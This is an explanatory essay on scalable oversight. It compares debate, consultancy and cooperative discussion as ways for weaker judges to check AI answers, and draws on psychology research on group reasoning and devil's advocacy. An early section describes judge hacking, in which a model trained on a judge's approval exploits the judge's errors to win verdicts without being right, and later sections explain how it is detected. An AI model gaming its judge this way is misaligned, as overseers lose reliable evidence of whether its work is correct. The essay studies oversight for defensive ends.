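# Cooperative and Adversarial Argument as Ways to Correct Answers in AI Oversight

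## What is being compared, and what counts as getting it right?

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how a weaker supervisor, either a person or a smaller, trusted AI model, can judge the work of a more capable AI system. In several proposals, the supervisor reads arguments about an answer from two or more AI systems and then decides whether to accept the answer. Some proposals have the systems argue against each other, like lawyers in court, while others have them reason together. Psychologists have studied much the same choice between adversarial and cooperative argument in human groups for decades.

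AI oversight needs ways to correct answers because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly by rewarding answers that a person, or a second model standing in for a person, approves of. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well human approval can guide a system. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling pictures. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but they recognise success when they see it. In a third group of tasks, the answer may hide a flaw too subtle for a person to notice, so approval is no longer good evidence that the answer is right. Training can make this worse. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model trained on a judge's approval learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, especially when the judge is the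 weaker of the two. Winning a verdict this way, without being right, is called judge hacking.

Irving and his co-authors proposed a second system that points out flaws. The flaws it alleges may also be hard to judge, so the first system replies, and the exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the person can check. They assume that checking one specific objection takes less skill than finding it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organiser who would find it hard to check a long schedule for conflicts but can easily compare two entries.

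A smaller example is enough to compare the formats. A programmer asks an AI system for a function that averages a list of numbers and returns zero when the list is empty. The system writes code that adds the numbers and divides by how many there are. The code passes every test the programmer can see, but on an empty list it divides by zero and crashes. The programmer, who is the judge, would approve the code after reading it and seeing the tests pass, but the right verdict is "incorrect".

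### Four choices behind two words

The words "cooperative" and "adversarial" run together several decisions that an experimenter can make separately.

A participant's side in an argument may be assigned or held. An experimenter can tell a system to argue that a program works, or can let it argue for whatever it concludes. Experimenters can ask people for their opinions beforehand, but it is less clear what it means for an AI model to hold a view. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked a model the question directly and treated its answer as its own choice. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked each model for a private answer in a separate query, which told the model that nobody would see the answer. They do not claim that this answer is what the model believes.

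Another decision concerns what the participants gain by. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, wrote down the possible payoffs for two debaters, A and B:

- In competitive debate, A's payoff is the probability that the judge adopts A's answer.
- In consensus-seeking discussion, both debaters' payoff is the probability that A and B give the same answer.
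- In collaborative debate, a debater's payoff is the mutual information between its message and the right answer, which means how much the message reduces uncertainty about the right answer, given everything already said.

Only the collaborative payoff is defined in terms of the right answer. These payoffs are idealisations. In many experiments the "reward" is only an instruction in the prompt, and nobody trains the models on the outcome. When the participants are people, the reward can be money. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, paid a bonus only if all three members of a group voted for the best candidate.

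In the debate game that Irving and his co-authors designed, participants may not concede. If one debater recommends Alaska for a vacation, the other suggests Bali, and the first then switches to Hawaii, the first loses because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. They acknowledge that this is unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk. The rule makes sense for debaters who have already trained until they open with their best argument.

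Finally, either a judge outside the argument or the group itself has to decide on an answer, and groups can count votes in different ways. Córdova et al. required a unanimous vote for a decision to count as correct, while Mansuri et al. took the most common answer and scored a tie as wrong.

| Format | Side | Participants gain by | May they concede? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Usually assigned | Winning the verdict | No | Judge |
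| Consultancy | Assigned in the standard version | Winning the verdict | No | Judge |
| Collaborative debate | Held | Helping the judge reach the right answer | Yes | Judge |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | Held | Reaching agreement | Yes | Group |
| Devil's advocate | Assigned | Opposing the prevailing view | Not while in the role | Group |
| Genuine dissent | Held | Usually the group's success | Yes, if persuaded | Group |

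The table simplifies some details, for example by using "usually assigned" even though practice has changed. In the 2018 proposal, each debater states its own answer, and the two answers may be the same. Many later experiments assign the debaters opposite answers.

Devil's advocacy and genuine dissent can look identical in a transcript, since in both one group member argues against the rest. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) nevertheless compared them as separate treatments in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. Charlan Nemeth gave part of the reason in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she said that in a role-play "you can't argue with the person who's pretending".

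### One faulty program in each format

Consultancy gives the judge a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) traces the format to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, in which the adviser argued for the correct answer in half the cases. If the adviser is assigned to argue that the program is correct, it points to the passing tests, and the judge approves a program that crashes. If it is assigned to argue that the program is incorrect, it has a reason to look for an input that breaks the code, and it may find the empty list. In open consultancy the adviser chooses its side, so an adviser that has overlooked the crash will defend the program in good faith, and nobody will contradict it. Double consultancy adds a second adviser, but neither sees the other's argument, so neither can respond if the other claims that passing the tests proves the program correct.

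In a debate, one system defends the program and another attacks it. The attacker names the empty list as an input the program handles wrongly. The defender might reply that nobody would average an empty list, and the attacker can then quote the programmer's instruction to return zero in that case. The judge would not have thought of this input but can quickly check the instruction.

Proposer-critic debate starts from an answer rather than from two sides. One model offers the answer, such as a program, and a second assesses it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree or disagree, and on coding tasks it can give the judge an input that makes the program fail. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues give the critic a stronger incentive to oppose the proposer. Their judge votes eight times, and if six votes favour the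 proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gains from votes against the proposer even when the program is correct.

Under collaborative debate, the system that defended the program can concede once it sees the counterexample. The judge then reads a transcript in which the dispute has ended. Consensus-seeking discussion has no judge. Three models might each post a verdict, read the others' verdicts and post again over several rounds. If two begin with "correct" and one with "incorrect", the outcome depends on whether the empty-list counterexample persuades the two before the third changes its verdict to match the majority.

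When a group is ready to approve the program, a devil's advocate with no particular flaw in mind may happen to raise the empty list, or may complain about the variable names instead. A dissenter who has watched the program crash knows exactly what to point at, though a sincere dissenter can also be mistaken.

A fair test needs to run the same formats on sound answers as well as faulty ones. If the program is repaired, a debater assigned to attack it must still raise an objection, and a judge who missed the crash may also fail to see that this objection is baseless.

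### What the judge is missing

An information gap exists when the arguers can see evidence that the judge cannot, as when the programmer knows only the lines of code that the debaters quote. Experimenters often create this gap by hiding an article from the judge. In the reading tasks of the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues gave the article only to the debaters and used a tool to check whether quoted passages appeared in it. A capability gap exists when everyone sees the same material but the arguers reason about it better, as when the programmer has all the code but does not think of the empty list.

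Whether the judge faces an information gap or a capability gap affects how much a positive result proves. With an information gap, one accurate quotation may be enough, so debate can succeed by supplying evidence. Elasky and colleagues make this point about the earlier hidden-article experiments. With a capability gap, the judge has to follow and check an argument, which is closer to what supervising a superhuman system would require. Real cases will probably mix the two, since an AI agent that has read ten thousand files knows more than its supervisor and may also reason better.

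Research on human groups mostly uses another arrangement, the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) defines it as a situation in which the group's full set of facts favours the best option, but no member can identify that option from their own facts. All members know the shared facts, only one member knows each unshared fact, and the unshared facts favour the best option.

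A hiring task in the style of Córdova's shows how this works (the ratings here are invented). Each candidate has ten attributes. All three members see the same four, and each member also sees two that nobody else sees. Candidate B is exceptional on only two attributes, both public. Candidate A is exceptional on one private attribute in each member's sheet and on none of the public ones. Each member therefore counts two points for B and one for A, so all three would vote for B, even though the full list has three points for A and two for B. In the actual experiment, there were three candidates and the members' sheets pointed to different ones, so those groups did not start with a shared mistake. In both versions, nobody in a hidden profile starts out knowing the answer, whereas a debater across an information gap often does.

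### Scoring a judge

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the simplest measure, but it has to be compared with chance. A coin toss gets 50% on questions with two options. For group decisions, the accuracy expected by chance depends on the voting rule. If three people each guess at random among three candidates, all of them pick the right one about 4% of the time, while at least two of them do so about 26% of the time.

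Accuracy also misleads when most answers are of one kind. Take 100 programs, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty, and four judges:

| Judge | Faulty programs rejected | Sound programs rejected | Accuracy | F1 | F2 | Macro-F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Lenient | 10 of 20 | 5 of 80 | 85% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
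| Suspicious | 18 of 20 | 18 of 80 | 80% | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Rejects everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 20% | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0 |

By accuracy, the suspicious judge is no better than one who approves everything unread. The other columns separate them.

F1 and F2 combine precision and recall. Here precision is the share of rejected programs that really are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty programs that the judge rejects. The lenient judge rejects 15 programs, 10 of them rightly, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50. The general formula is

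F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

Setting β to 1 gives F1, which weights precision and recall equally and is 0.57 for the lenient judge. Setting β to 2 gives F2, which puts more weight on recall. Chen and colleagues prefer F2 because they care most about whether any error is missed. However, a judge who rejects everything, shown in the last row of the table, gets a higher F2 than the lenient judge. If half the programs were faulty, rejecting all of them would give an F2 of 0.83. A high F2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common errors are.

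Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for spotting faulty programs and one for recognising sound ones. For the lenient judge the two scores are 0.57 and 0.91, which average to 0.74. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because a format can bias a judge towards one verdict, especially towards agreeing with a lone adviser, and that bias can raise the judge's accuracy score.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes at once. Count a rejected faulty program as a true positive (TP), an approved sound one as a true negative (TN), a rejected sound one as a false positive (FP) and an approved faulty one as a false negative (FN). Then

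MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The lenient judge's MCC is (10 × 75 − 5 × 10) / √(15 × 20 × 80 × 85), or about 0.49. A perfect judge scores 1, a judge who is always wrong scores −1, and verdicts unrelated to the truth score around 0. If a judge gives every program the same verdict, the formula divides zero by zero, and the score is 0 by convention. In their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign that a model is hacking its judge. MCC suits this purpose because it drops if the judge becomes either too lenient or too strict.

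### Better than what?

These scores mean little without knowing how well the judge would have done without the format. The obvious baseline is the judge alone, but many studies have compared debate with consultancy instead, and the comparison then depends heavily on how the consultancy is designed. If the adviser's side is assigned at random, a judge who always agrees with the adviser is right exactly half the time. In open consultancy, the same judge is right as often as the adviser is, which would have meant 84% on the text-only tasks without a hidden article in the 2024 study. Kenton and colleagues themselves call assigned consultancy a weak baseline, so beating it is only modest evidence for debate.

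A second comparison is with the better adviser alone. If one model is right 80% of the time and its partner 60%, an exchange that ends at 75% is more accurate than the partner but less accurate than the stronger model alone. This baseline needs care in oversight, because a supervisor who always accepts the stronger model's answer may get the highest average accuracy but won't do the job of catching that model's errors.

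A group that discusses its answers should also have to beat a simple vote. If three members are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time without any discussion. Mansuri and colleagues therefore define the gain from discussion as the group's accuracy after discussion minus the accuracy of the same voting rule before it.

Argument uses extra computation, which can improve answers by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore let single models and votes use as many attempts as they could make with the same amount of computation as the debaters. Elasky's team used double consultancy for a similar purpose. It adds a second adviser but no critic, so it tests whether debate's advantage comes from the criticism or from the extra work.

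## Does group discussion help people find the right answer?

A majority vote corrects mistakes only when most of the voters are right. Psychologists have tested whether discussion can do more by using puzzles that nearly everyone gets wrong alone, so that a vote would confirm the error. The best known is the selection task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1966.

Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They show A, K, 4 and 7. The participant has to decide which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

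Most people choose A and 4, but the correct choice is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Neither the 4 nor the K can break it, because the rule allows any number behind a consonant.

Asking what turning over the 4 could show can be enough to change someone's mind. A vowel would fit the rule and a consonant would be irrelevant, so neither could prove the rule false. Few people come up with this argument, but it is easy to follow. The debate proposal by Irving and his co-authors also relies on objections being easier to check than to find.

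### Groups on the Wason task

In *Collaborative reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates, with 32 working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups. Eight of the ten groups whose members gave their own answers before talking succeeded, as did seven of the ten that went straight into discussion. With only 20 groups, the true success rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, but even 50% is far above 9%.

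Later experiments found smaller gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) gives the figures for two replications. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007), 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved the task. In *The benefits of argumentation are cross-culturally robust* (Mercier, Deguchi and colleagues, 2016), 20% of individuals and 63% of groups solved it. Mercier and colleagues ran their experiment in Japan because earlier results came from Westerners, who might be unusually comfortable with open debate. *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population* (Castelain, Girotto and colleagues) found that discussion also improved reasoning among indigenous Maya in Guatemala.

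*The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford, 2024) analyses a much larger data set, with 500 online groups of two to five people. Participants answered alone, discussed the task by text, and then answered alone again. They earned a quarter of a point for each of the four cards they handled correctly. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.72, and 64% of the groups improved. The gain is modest, especially since the most common wrong answer already earns 0.5.

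People tend to underestimate how much discussion helps. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups do on the Wason task. Their samples came from the United States, India and Japan, and included European managers and psychologists who study reasoning. Every sample underestimated how much better groups do, even after the researchers had explained the right answer.

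### When one correct member is enough

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin described several ways a group might combine its members' answers into one. *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (Massolo and Traversi, 2025) tested the two models at opposite ends of his list. In the majority model, a group adopts an answer if two-thirds of its members already hold it. In the truth-wins model, a group reaches the right answer if at least one member has it. Laughlin found that the easier an answer is to demonstrate, the fewer members need to hold it at the start for the group to adopt it.

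The two models give very different predictions for the Wason task. Suppose each person has a 9% chance of solving it alone. The chance that at least one member of a group of five solves it alone is 1 − 0.91<sup>5</sup>, or 38%, and for a group of six it is 43%. The chance that a majority of the five solve it alone is below 1%.

Moshman and Geil's 75% is well above both predictions. Some of their groups reached the right answer even though no member had started with it. Karadzhov and colleagues found the same in 44% of the groups where at least one member finished with the right answer. This can happen when one member notices that the 4 is useless and another notices that the 7 could break the rule.

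### Do arguments or confidence carry the answer?

A member who is right might convince the others with a good argument or just by sounding sure. If members are persuaded mainly by confidence, the group will adopt a confidently stated mistake as readily as a correct answer.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, first tested whether arguments persuade people when signs of confidence are removed. They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. After each answer, the student read a printed argument from an earlier participant, without phrases that express confidence, such as "it's obvious". Students who had been wrong and read an argument for the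 right answer switched in 18 of 40 cases (45%). In the 35 cases where a student had been right and read an argument for the wrong answer, nobody switched.

Another puzzle tested whether confident people resist good arguments. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Among 166 online participants who gave this wrong answer, 39% switched after reading one argument, and nearly all of those could then explain why. People who had been very sure of their answer switched about as often as people who had been less sure.

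The researchers also tested whether the argument had persuaded people only because it sounded clever. They asked other participants whether a married person was looking at another married person, a question whose answer, unlike the original's, depends on whether Linda is married. They then presented the same arguments as before. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by the argument that no longer worked.

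Face-to-face discussion gives confident people more room to dominate, so Trouche and colleagues also had groups of three to five students solve the Linda puzzle together. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups at least one member had solved it alone, and all 11 adopted that member's answer. This count leaves out one group that had a correct member but settled on a different answer, arguing that some people, such as widowers, may be neither "married" nor "not married". In five of the 11 groups, one person convinced others who had all agreed on a different answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had been wrong.

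Discussion also taught some of the students how to solve such puzzles. Afterwards, 39% of the students could solve two new versions alone. The right answer to one of these was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would have got it wrong.

Confidence still mattered in one of their experiments, in which French ten-year-olds solved three arithmetic problems. On two problems, 14 of 15 groups with a correct member reached the right answer. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and the most confident children often led their groups to the wrong answer. The children who solved this problem could justify their answers, so a group may not accept a sound argument even when one of its members can give it.

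Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested whether people need to hear arguments or only to see other people's answers. In Lyon, 226 students in 12 groups of about 19 worked on the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles, first alone. Students in six groups then discussed the puzzles with their neighbours, while those in the other six could only look at their neighbours' answers. Right answers spread quickly in the groups that talked, even where only 2 of 14 or 3 of 24 students had started with them. In the silent groups, the share of right answers grew no faster than it had when students worked alone. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start and nobody had found it by the end, so discussion seems to spread a correct answer more reliably than it produces one.

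In an online follow-up, Claidière and colleagues told some participants that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer to the Linda puzzle. Nobody who had answered wrong switched. When participants also saw an argument for each answer, 62% switched if told that a majority had given the right answer, and 47% if told that a minority had. The sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real.

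The experimenters also tested the effect of their authority by telling participants which answer was correct. This alone persuaded 39% of those who had been wrong, and adding an argument raised the figure to 78%. However, only about a third of the people who accepted the answer on trust could give a complete argument for it, compared with 63% of those who had also read an argument.

### The argumentative theory of reasoning

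Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for these results in *Why do humans reason?* (2011). According to their argumentative theory, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to judge other people's arguments, rather than to reach better conclusions alone.

If this is right, people should look mostly for reasons that support what they already think, which psychologists call myside bias. They should also judge other people's arguments better than they criticise their own. Someone reasoning alone will then collect support for a first guess, which may be wrong. In a group that disagrees, members look for support for different answers, and each has to convince the others.

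The experiments fit this theory well. Many people who had missed the flaw in their own answer recognised it after reading a sentence or two from a stranger, while bad arguments persuaded almost nobody. Castelain and colleagues attribute the gains among the Maya to the same combination of myside bias and sound judgement of other people's arguments.

The evidence for the claim about evolution is weaker. Even if people had evolved to reason alone, a puzzle would probably become easier once somebody explained it. Trouche and colleagues also chose their problems because arguments were most likely to matter there. Their results show that people can judge an argument on its merits, but not how often they do so on messier questions.

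### Disagreement that nobody assigned

These groups can be called collaborative because their members looked for an answer together and nobody told any of them to oppose the others. They still had conflict. In five of the Linda groups, one member had to tell classmates who all agreed with each other that they were wrong. Unlike an appointed devil's advocate, that member believed the objection and could explain it.

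Disagreement may help even when nobody starts out right. Karadzhov and colleagues counted how many different answers the members of each group gave before talking. Groups with more varied answers improved more, whether or not one of those answers was correct. The researchers did not assign people to groups based on their answers, so something else about the varied groups could explain part of the difference. Group size does not seem to be the explanation, since it did not help predict improvement once the researchers accounted for the variety of answers.

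The participants may not even need a common goal. Maciejovsky and Budescu found that people learned to solve the Wason task about as well in competitive auctions, where their incentives conflicted, as in cooperative face-to-face groups. The researchers think this happened because participants pooled information and got feedback from their payoffs. That feedback makes it hard to compare auctions with ordinary discussion, since people who talk about a puzzle don't usually find out as they go whether they are right. In *Teams Make You Smarter*, Maciejovsky, Sutter and colleagues (2010) found that teams of traders in this kind of setting still learned the solution faster than individual traders.

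### Where discussion fails

If every member of a group makes the same mistake, nobody has a reason to object. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 Argentinian students, alone or in groups, whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. One argument was that no writer is an actress and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises allow every writer to be a famous woman. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one, individuals were right 61% of the time and groups only 50%. On valid arguments, groups were right 81% of the time and individuals 68%.

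Massolo and Traversi compared arguments about everyday facts with arguments about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020. Groups outperformed individuals on both, 78% to 71% on the facts and 77% to 67% on abortion. With factual content, the truth-wins model matched 79% of the groups' answers and the majority model matched 69%. With abortion, the majority model matched 48% of the groups' correct answers and the truth-wins model only 21%. Massolo and Traversi suggest that members may have argued for their ideological position instead of the correct logical answer, though they call this highly speculative.

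This result calls for caution because 92% of participants supported abortion rights, so most groups had no ideological disagreement. The percentages for factual content also cover all group answers, while those for abortion cover only the correct ones. When only one member had been right beforehand, the group succeeded 27% of the time with factual content and in 7 of 17 cases with abortion. If ideology were preventing correct members from convincing their groups, one would expect a lower success rate for abortion. The rate for factual content may be low because participants only had to answer yes or no, so a lone correct member could have guessed and had no argument to offer.

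Groups can also settle on a compromise. In a working paper, the economist Jingjing Zhang and co-authors studied a game in which players bid for a company. When group members disagreed, they tended to choose the middle proposal instead of the best one. Groups did better than individuals in a simple version of the game but worse in a harder one.

Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, tested whether discussion helps people judge political facts, which they can't work out from the question alone. In 2019 they asked 250 students in Pittsburgh to judge statements about politics and general knowledge, half of them claims by politicians. Groups of five decided by majority vote whether each statement was true, and every member earned a dollar if the group was right. Some groups could chat by text for up to three minutes before voting.

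Chat raised the groups' accuracy from 53% to 60% overall. Burdea and Woon then sorted the statements by how often students had been right beforehand, in an analysis that they describe as exploratory:

| Statements | Individual votes, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, no chat | Group decisions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 81% | 92% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 57% | 52% | 56% |
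| Hard | 33% | 44% | 22% | 44% |

Chat therefore helped groups when their members tended to be wrong and hurt them when they tended to be right. Burdea and Woon suggest that discussing an easy statement may create doubt and confusion. But individual votes on easy statements were slightly more accurate with chat, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

The way votes add up explains the pattern better. Chat raised the share of unanimous votes from 15–20% to 65–70%. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time, because the others usually outvote anyone who makes a mistake. If all five always vote the same way, the group is no more accurate than one member. With chat, that would give 81% on easy statements, close to the 83% that Burdea and Woon observed. On hard statements, voting alike helps the group. If five people vote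 independently and each is right 33% of the time, their majority is right only about 20% of the time. If they vote alike and each is right 44% of the time, their majority is also right 44% of the time.

Chatting did not reliably lead these groups to the right answer. A group was much more likely to be right if its most talkative and most confident members had started out right, but the number of members who had started out right made little difference. Every group that chatted was right to reject the statement that Rome hosted the 1896 Olympics, which took place in Athens, but they all also rejected a senator's claim that 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks for gun sales, which the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated true. Someone who half-remembers a poll can't prove the figure to four sceptics the way someone who has solved the Linda puzzle can prove the answer.

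Deciding when to let a group talk is therefore difficult in practice. Burdea and Woon could tell easy statements from hard ones because they already knew the answers. They suggest that an organiser who does not know the answers might ask experts or a pilot group to rate how difficult a question is. However, a question with a tempting wrong answer may not seem difficult. In one of Trouche's experiments, more than a third of the people who got the Linda puzzle wrong chose the highest confidence rating.

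## Is an appointed devil's advocate as good as a real dissenter?

When everyone in a group shares a mistake, an organiser may find no real dissenter but can always appoint someone to object. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth traces this practice to the Catholic Church, which in 1587 gave a "devil's advocate" the job of arguing against each candidate for sainthood. The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa it invited a real critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud.

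Many organisations still appoint devil's advocates, and researchers have begun to give the role to AI systems. They hope to get the benefits of disagreement without the bad feeling. If only the arguments matter, an appointed advocate should help a group as much as a sincere dissenter who makes the same points. Nemeth doubted this, and she and her colleagues tested it in two experiments published in 2001.

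### The same script, with and without the role

In the first experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges, from "$1 to $75,000" up to "over $525,000". Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000, as the researchers had expected from a pretest.

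The participants thought they were reading one another's arguments, but the researchers had written all the arguments in advance. Each participant saw two other members agree with them. In one condition, the last member agreed as well. In another, that member argued for high compensation and appeared to mean it. In a third, the member made the same arguments, but the participants knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. They did not know what the advocate really thought.

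Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers separated people's own ideas from paraphrases of the case file or of other members' comments, and noted which side each thought supported. People who had faced a sincere dissenter generally had the most ideas of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held. Nemeth concluded that they were convincing themselves they had been right.

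One possible reason is that nobody knew what the advocate believed. In the second experiment, groups of four therefore discussed a management problem over eight rounds, with an accomplice of the experimenters typing the same scripted objections in every condition. The accomplice was either a genuine dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate:

- The other members did not know the advocate's real opinion.
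- They knew that the advocate really agreed with the majority.
- They knew that the advocate believed the position he or she was arguing.

The last kind of advocate differed from the genuine dissenter only in that the experimenter had asked for the objections. Participants then wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions. Nemeth and colleagues found that the genuine dissenter produced better results than all three kinds of advocate. Results did not differ among the three kinds on any measure, so it made no difference whether the group knew that the advocate was sincere.

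### Why would the role matter?

Nemeth argues that people respond to conviction. Someone who keeps disagreeing without being asked takes a social risk. The others then have to consider that they may be wrong, and they start to examine the issue much as they did when first forming an opinion. In the Behavioral Scientist interview, Nemeth compared the effect of this kind of disagreement to "a smack on the head". An appointed advocate doesn't take that social risk, and the others can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part, so they use the objections to rehearse their own defence.

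A simpler explanation is that an unprompted objection is itself evidence, since it shows that somebody considered the same case and reached a different conclusion. This could explain the result of the first experiment but not the second, where some participants knew that the advocate had reached a different conclusion and still did no better.

That condition is good evidence that the role itself weakens an objection, but weaker evidence for Nemeth's explanation. The researchers varied whether the dissenter had a role, but did not separately vary how much courage the dissenter seemed to show. Listeners might, for example, treat any appointed critic's objections as a formality, whatever they think of the critic's courage. The researchers also observed people defending their first view in the first experiment, whereas the main result of the second concerned the number and quality of solutions.

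Using a script kept the arguments identical but prevented any real conversation with the dissenter. In a meeting, a sincere dissenter can usually explain the objection further, while an appointed one may run out of things to say. But a skilled advocate might engage people who would ignore a typed message. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that the effects on people who read a dissenting opinion alone may not carry over to groups that discuss it.

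More importantly, neither experiment measured whether people got the right answer. There is no correct price for pain and suffering, and a longer list of creative solutions does not guarantee that a group will choose the best one. Considering both sides is useful to someone who started out wrong, but it could also lead someone to abandon a correct view.

An arguer's conviction may also matter less when the argument amounts to a proof. Trouche and colleagues persuaded people with printed arguments, but those people could check the reasoning themselves. Someone deciding how much compensation an injured person deserves has to rely more on judgement, and perhaps on how seriously other people take the question.

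Nemeth describes one substitute for a dissenter that she thinks comes close to a real one. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have decided to buy a stock must spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. She contrasts this with chatting about the other side for ten minutes. The firm is only an example, and she cites no experiment comparing its memos with real dissent.

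### The older case for appointing a critic

Management researchers had been testing appointed opposition since the 1970s, with much more favourable results. They concentrated on devil's advocacy and on dialectical inquiry, in which someone also defends a rival plan. They compared both with ordinary consensus discussion or with an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments as evidence that these techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk also conclude in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found both techniques better than relying on an unchallenged expert.

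David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared all three group methods in 1986. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better recommendations than consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found the same trade-off between quality and acceptance among fast-rising middle managers. The managers' groups also improved with experience.

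These results are compatible with Nemeth's. The management researchers compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. An appointed critic could easily be better than no critic but not as good as a sincere dissenter.

Their measure of quality is also limited, because a strategy case has no answer key and the researchers had to rely on ratings of the recommendations. Some earlier studies used tasks with a right answer, such as predicting a company's price-earnings ratio from other financial figures. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the findings from this kind of research equivocal. Schweiger and Finger's own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material might matter, and they questioned whether earlier researchers had applied the two techniques properly.

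Forecasts can also be checked against a right answer. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which groups of five students predicted a campus shop's sales for the following month. Some groups had to think of every reason sales might be higher or lower than the average of their first estimates. This reduced the error by 1.3% compared with using that average, while ordinary consensus discussion reduced it by 0.8%. Groups that chose their best member to answer reduced it by 7.5%. The experiment was small and nobody had to oppose the others, but it gives little reason to expect much from structured disagreement on this kind of task.

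Reviewers disagree about how to read the wider evidence. Collins cites a 1996 review by Gary Katzenstein to support the view that research on devil's advocates is mixed, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite the same review, along with Schwenk's, to support the claim that these techniques improve decisions.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) also point out, in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, that the typical experiments on these techniques gave every group member the same information. A critic might therefore have helped each member make better use of facts they already had, which a written critique could do for someone working alone. The experiments did not show that a critic helps a group combine what different members know.

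### Disagreement between people who are all wrong

Hidden profiles test that, because they have a right answer that no member can identify from their own facts alone. In the original experiment, Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start. Instead, 12% of the groups meant to disagree chose the best option, compared with 24% of those meant to agree. The difference may be weak evidence about disagreement, since at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of opinions that the researchers had tried to create.

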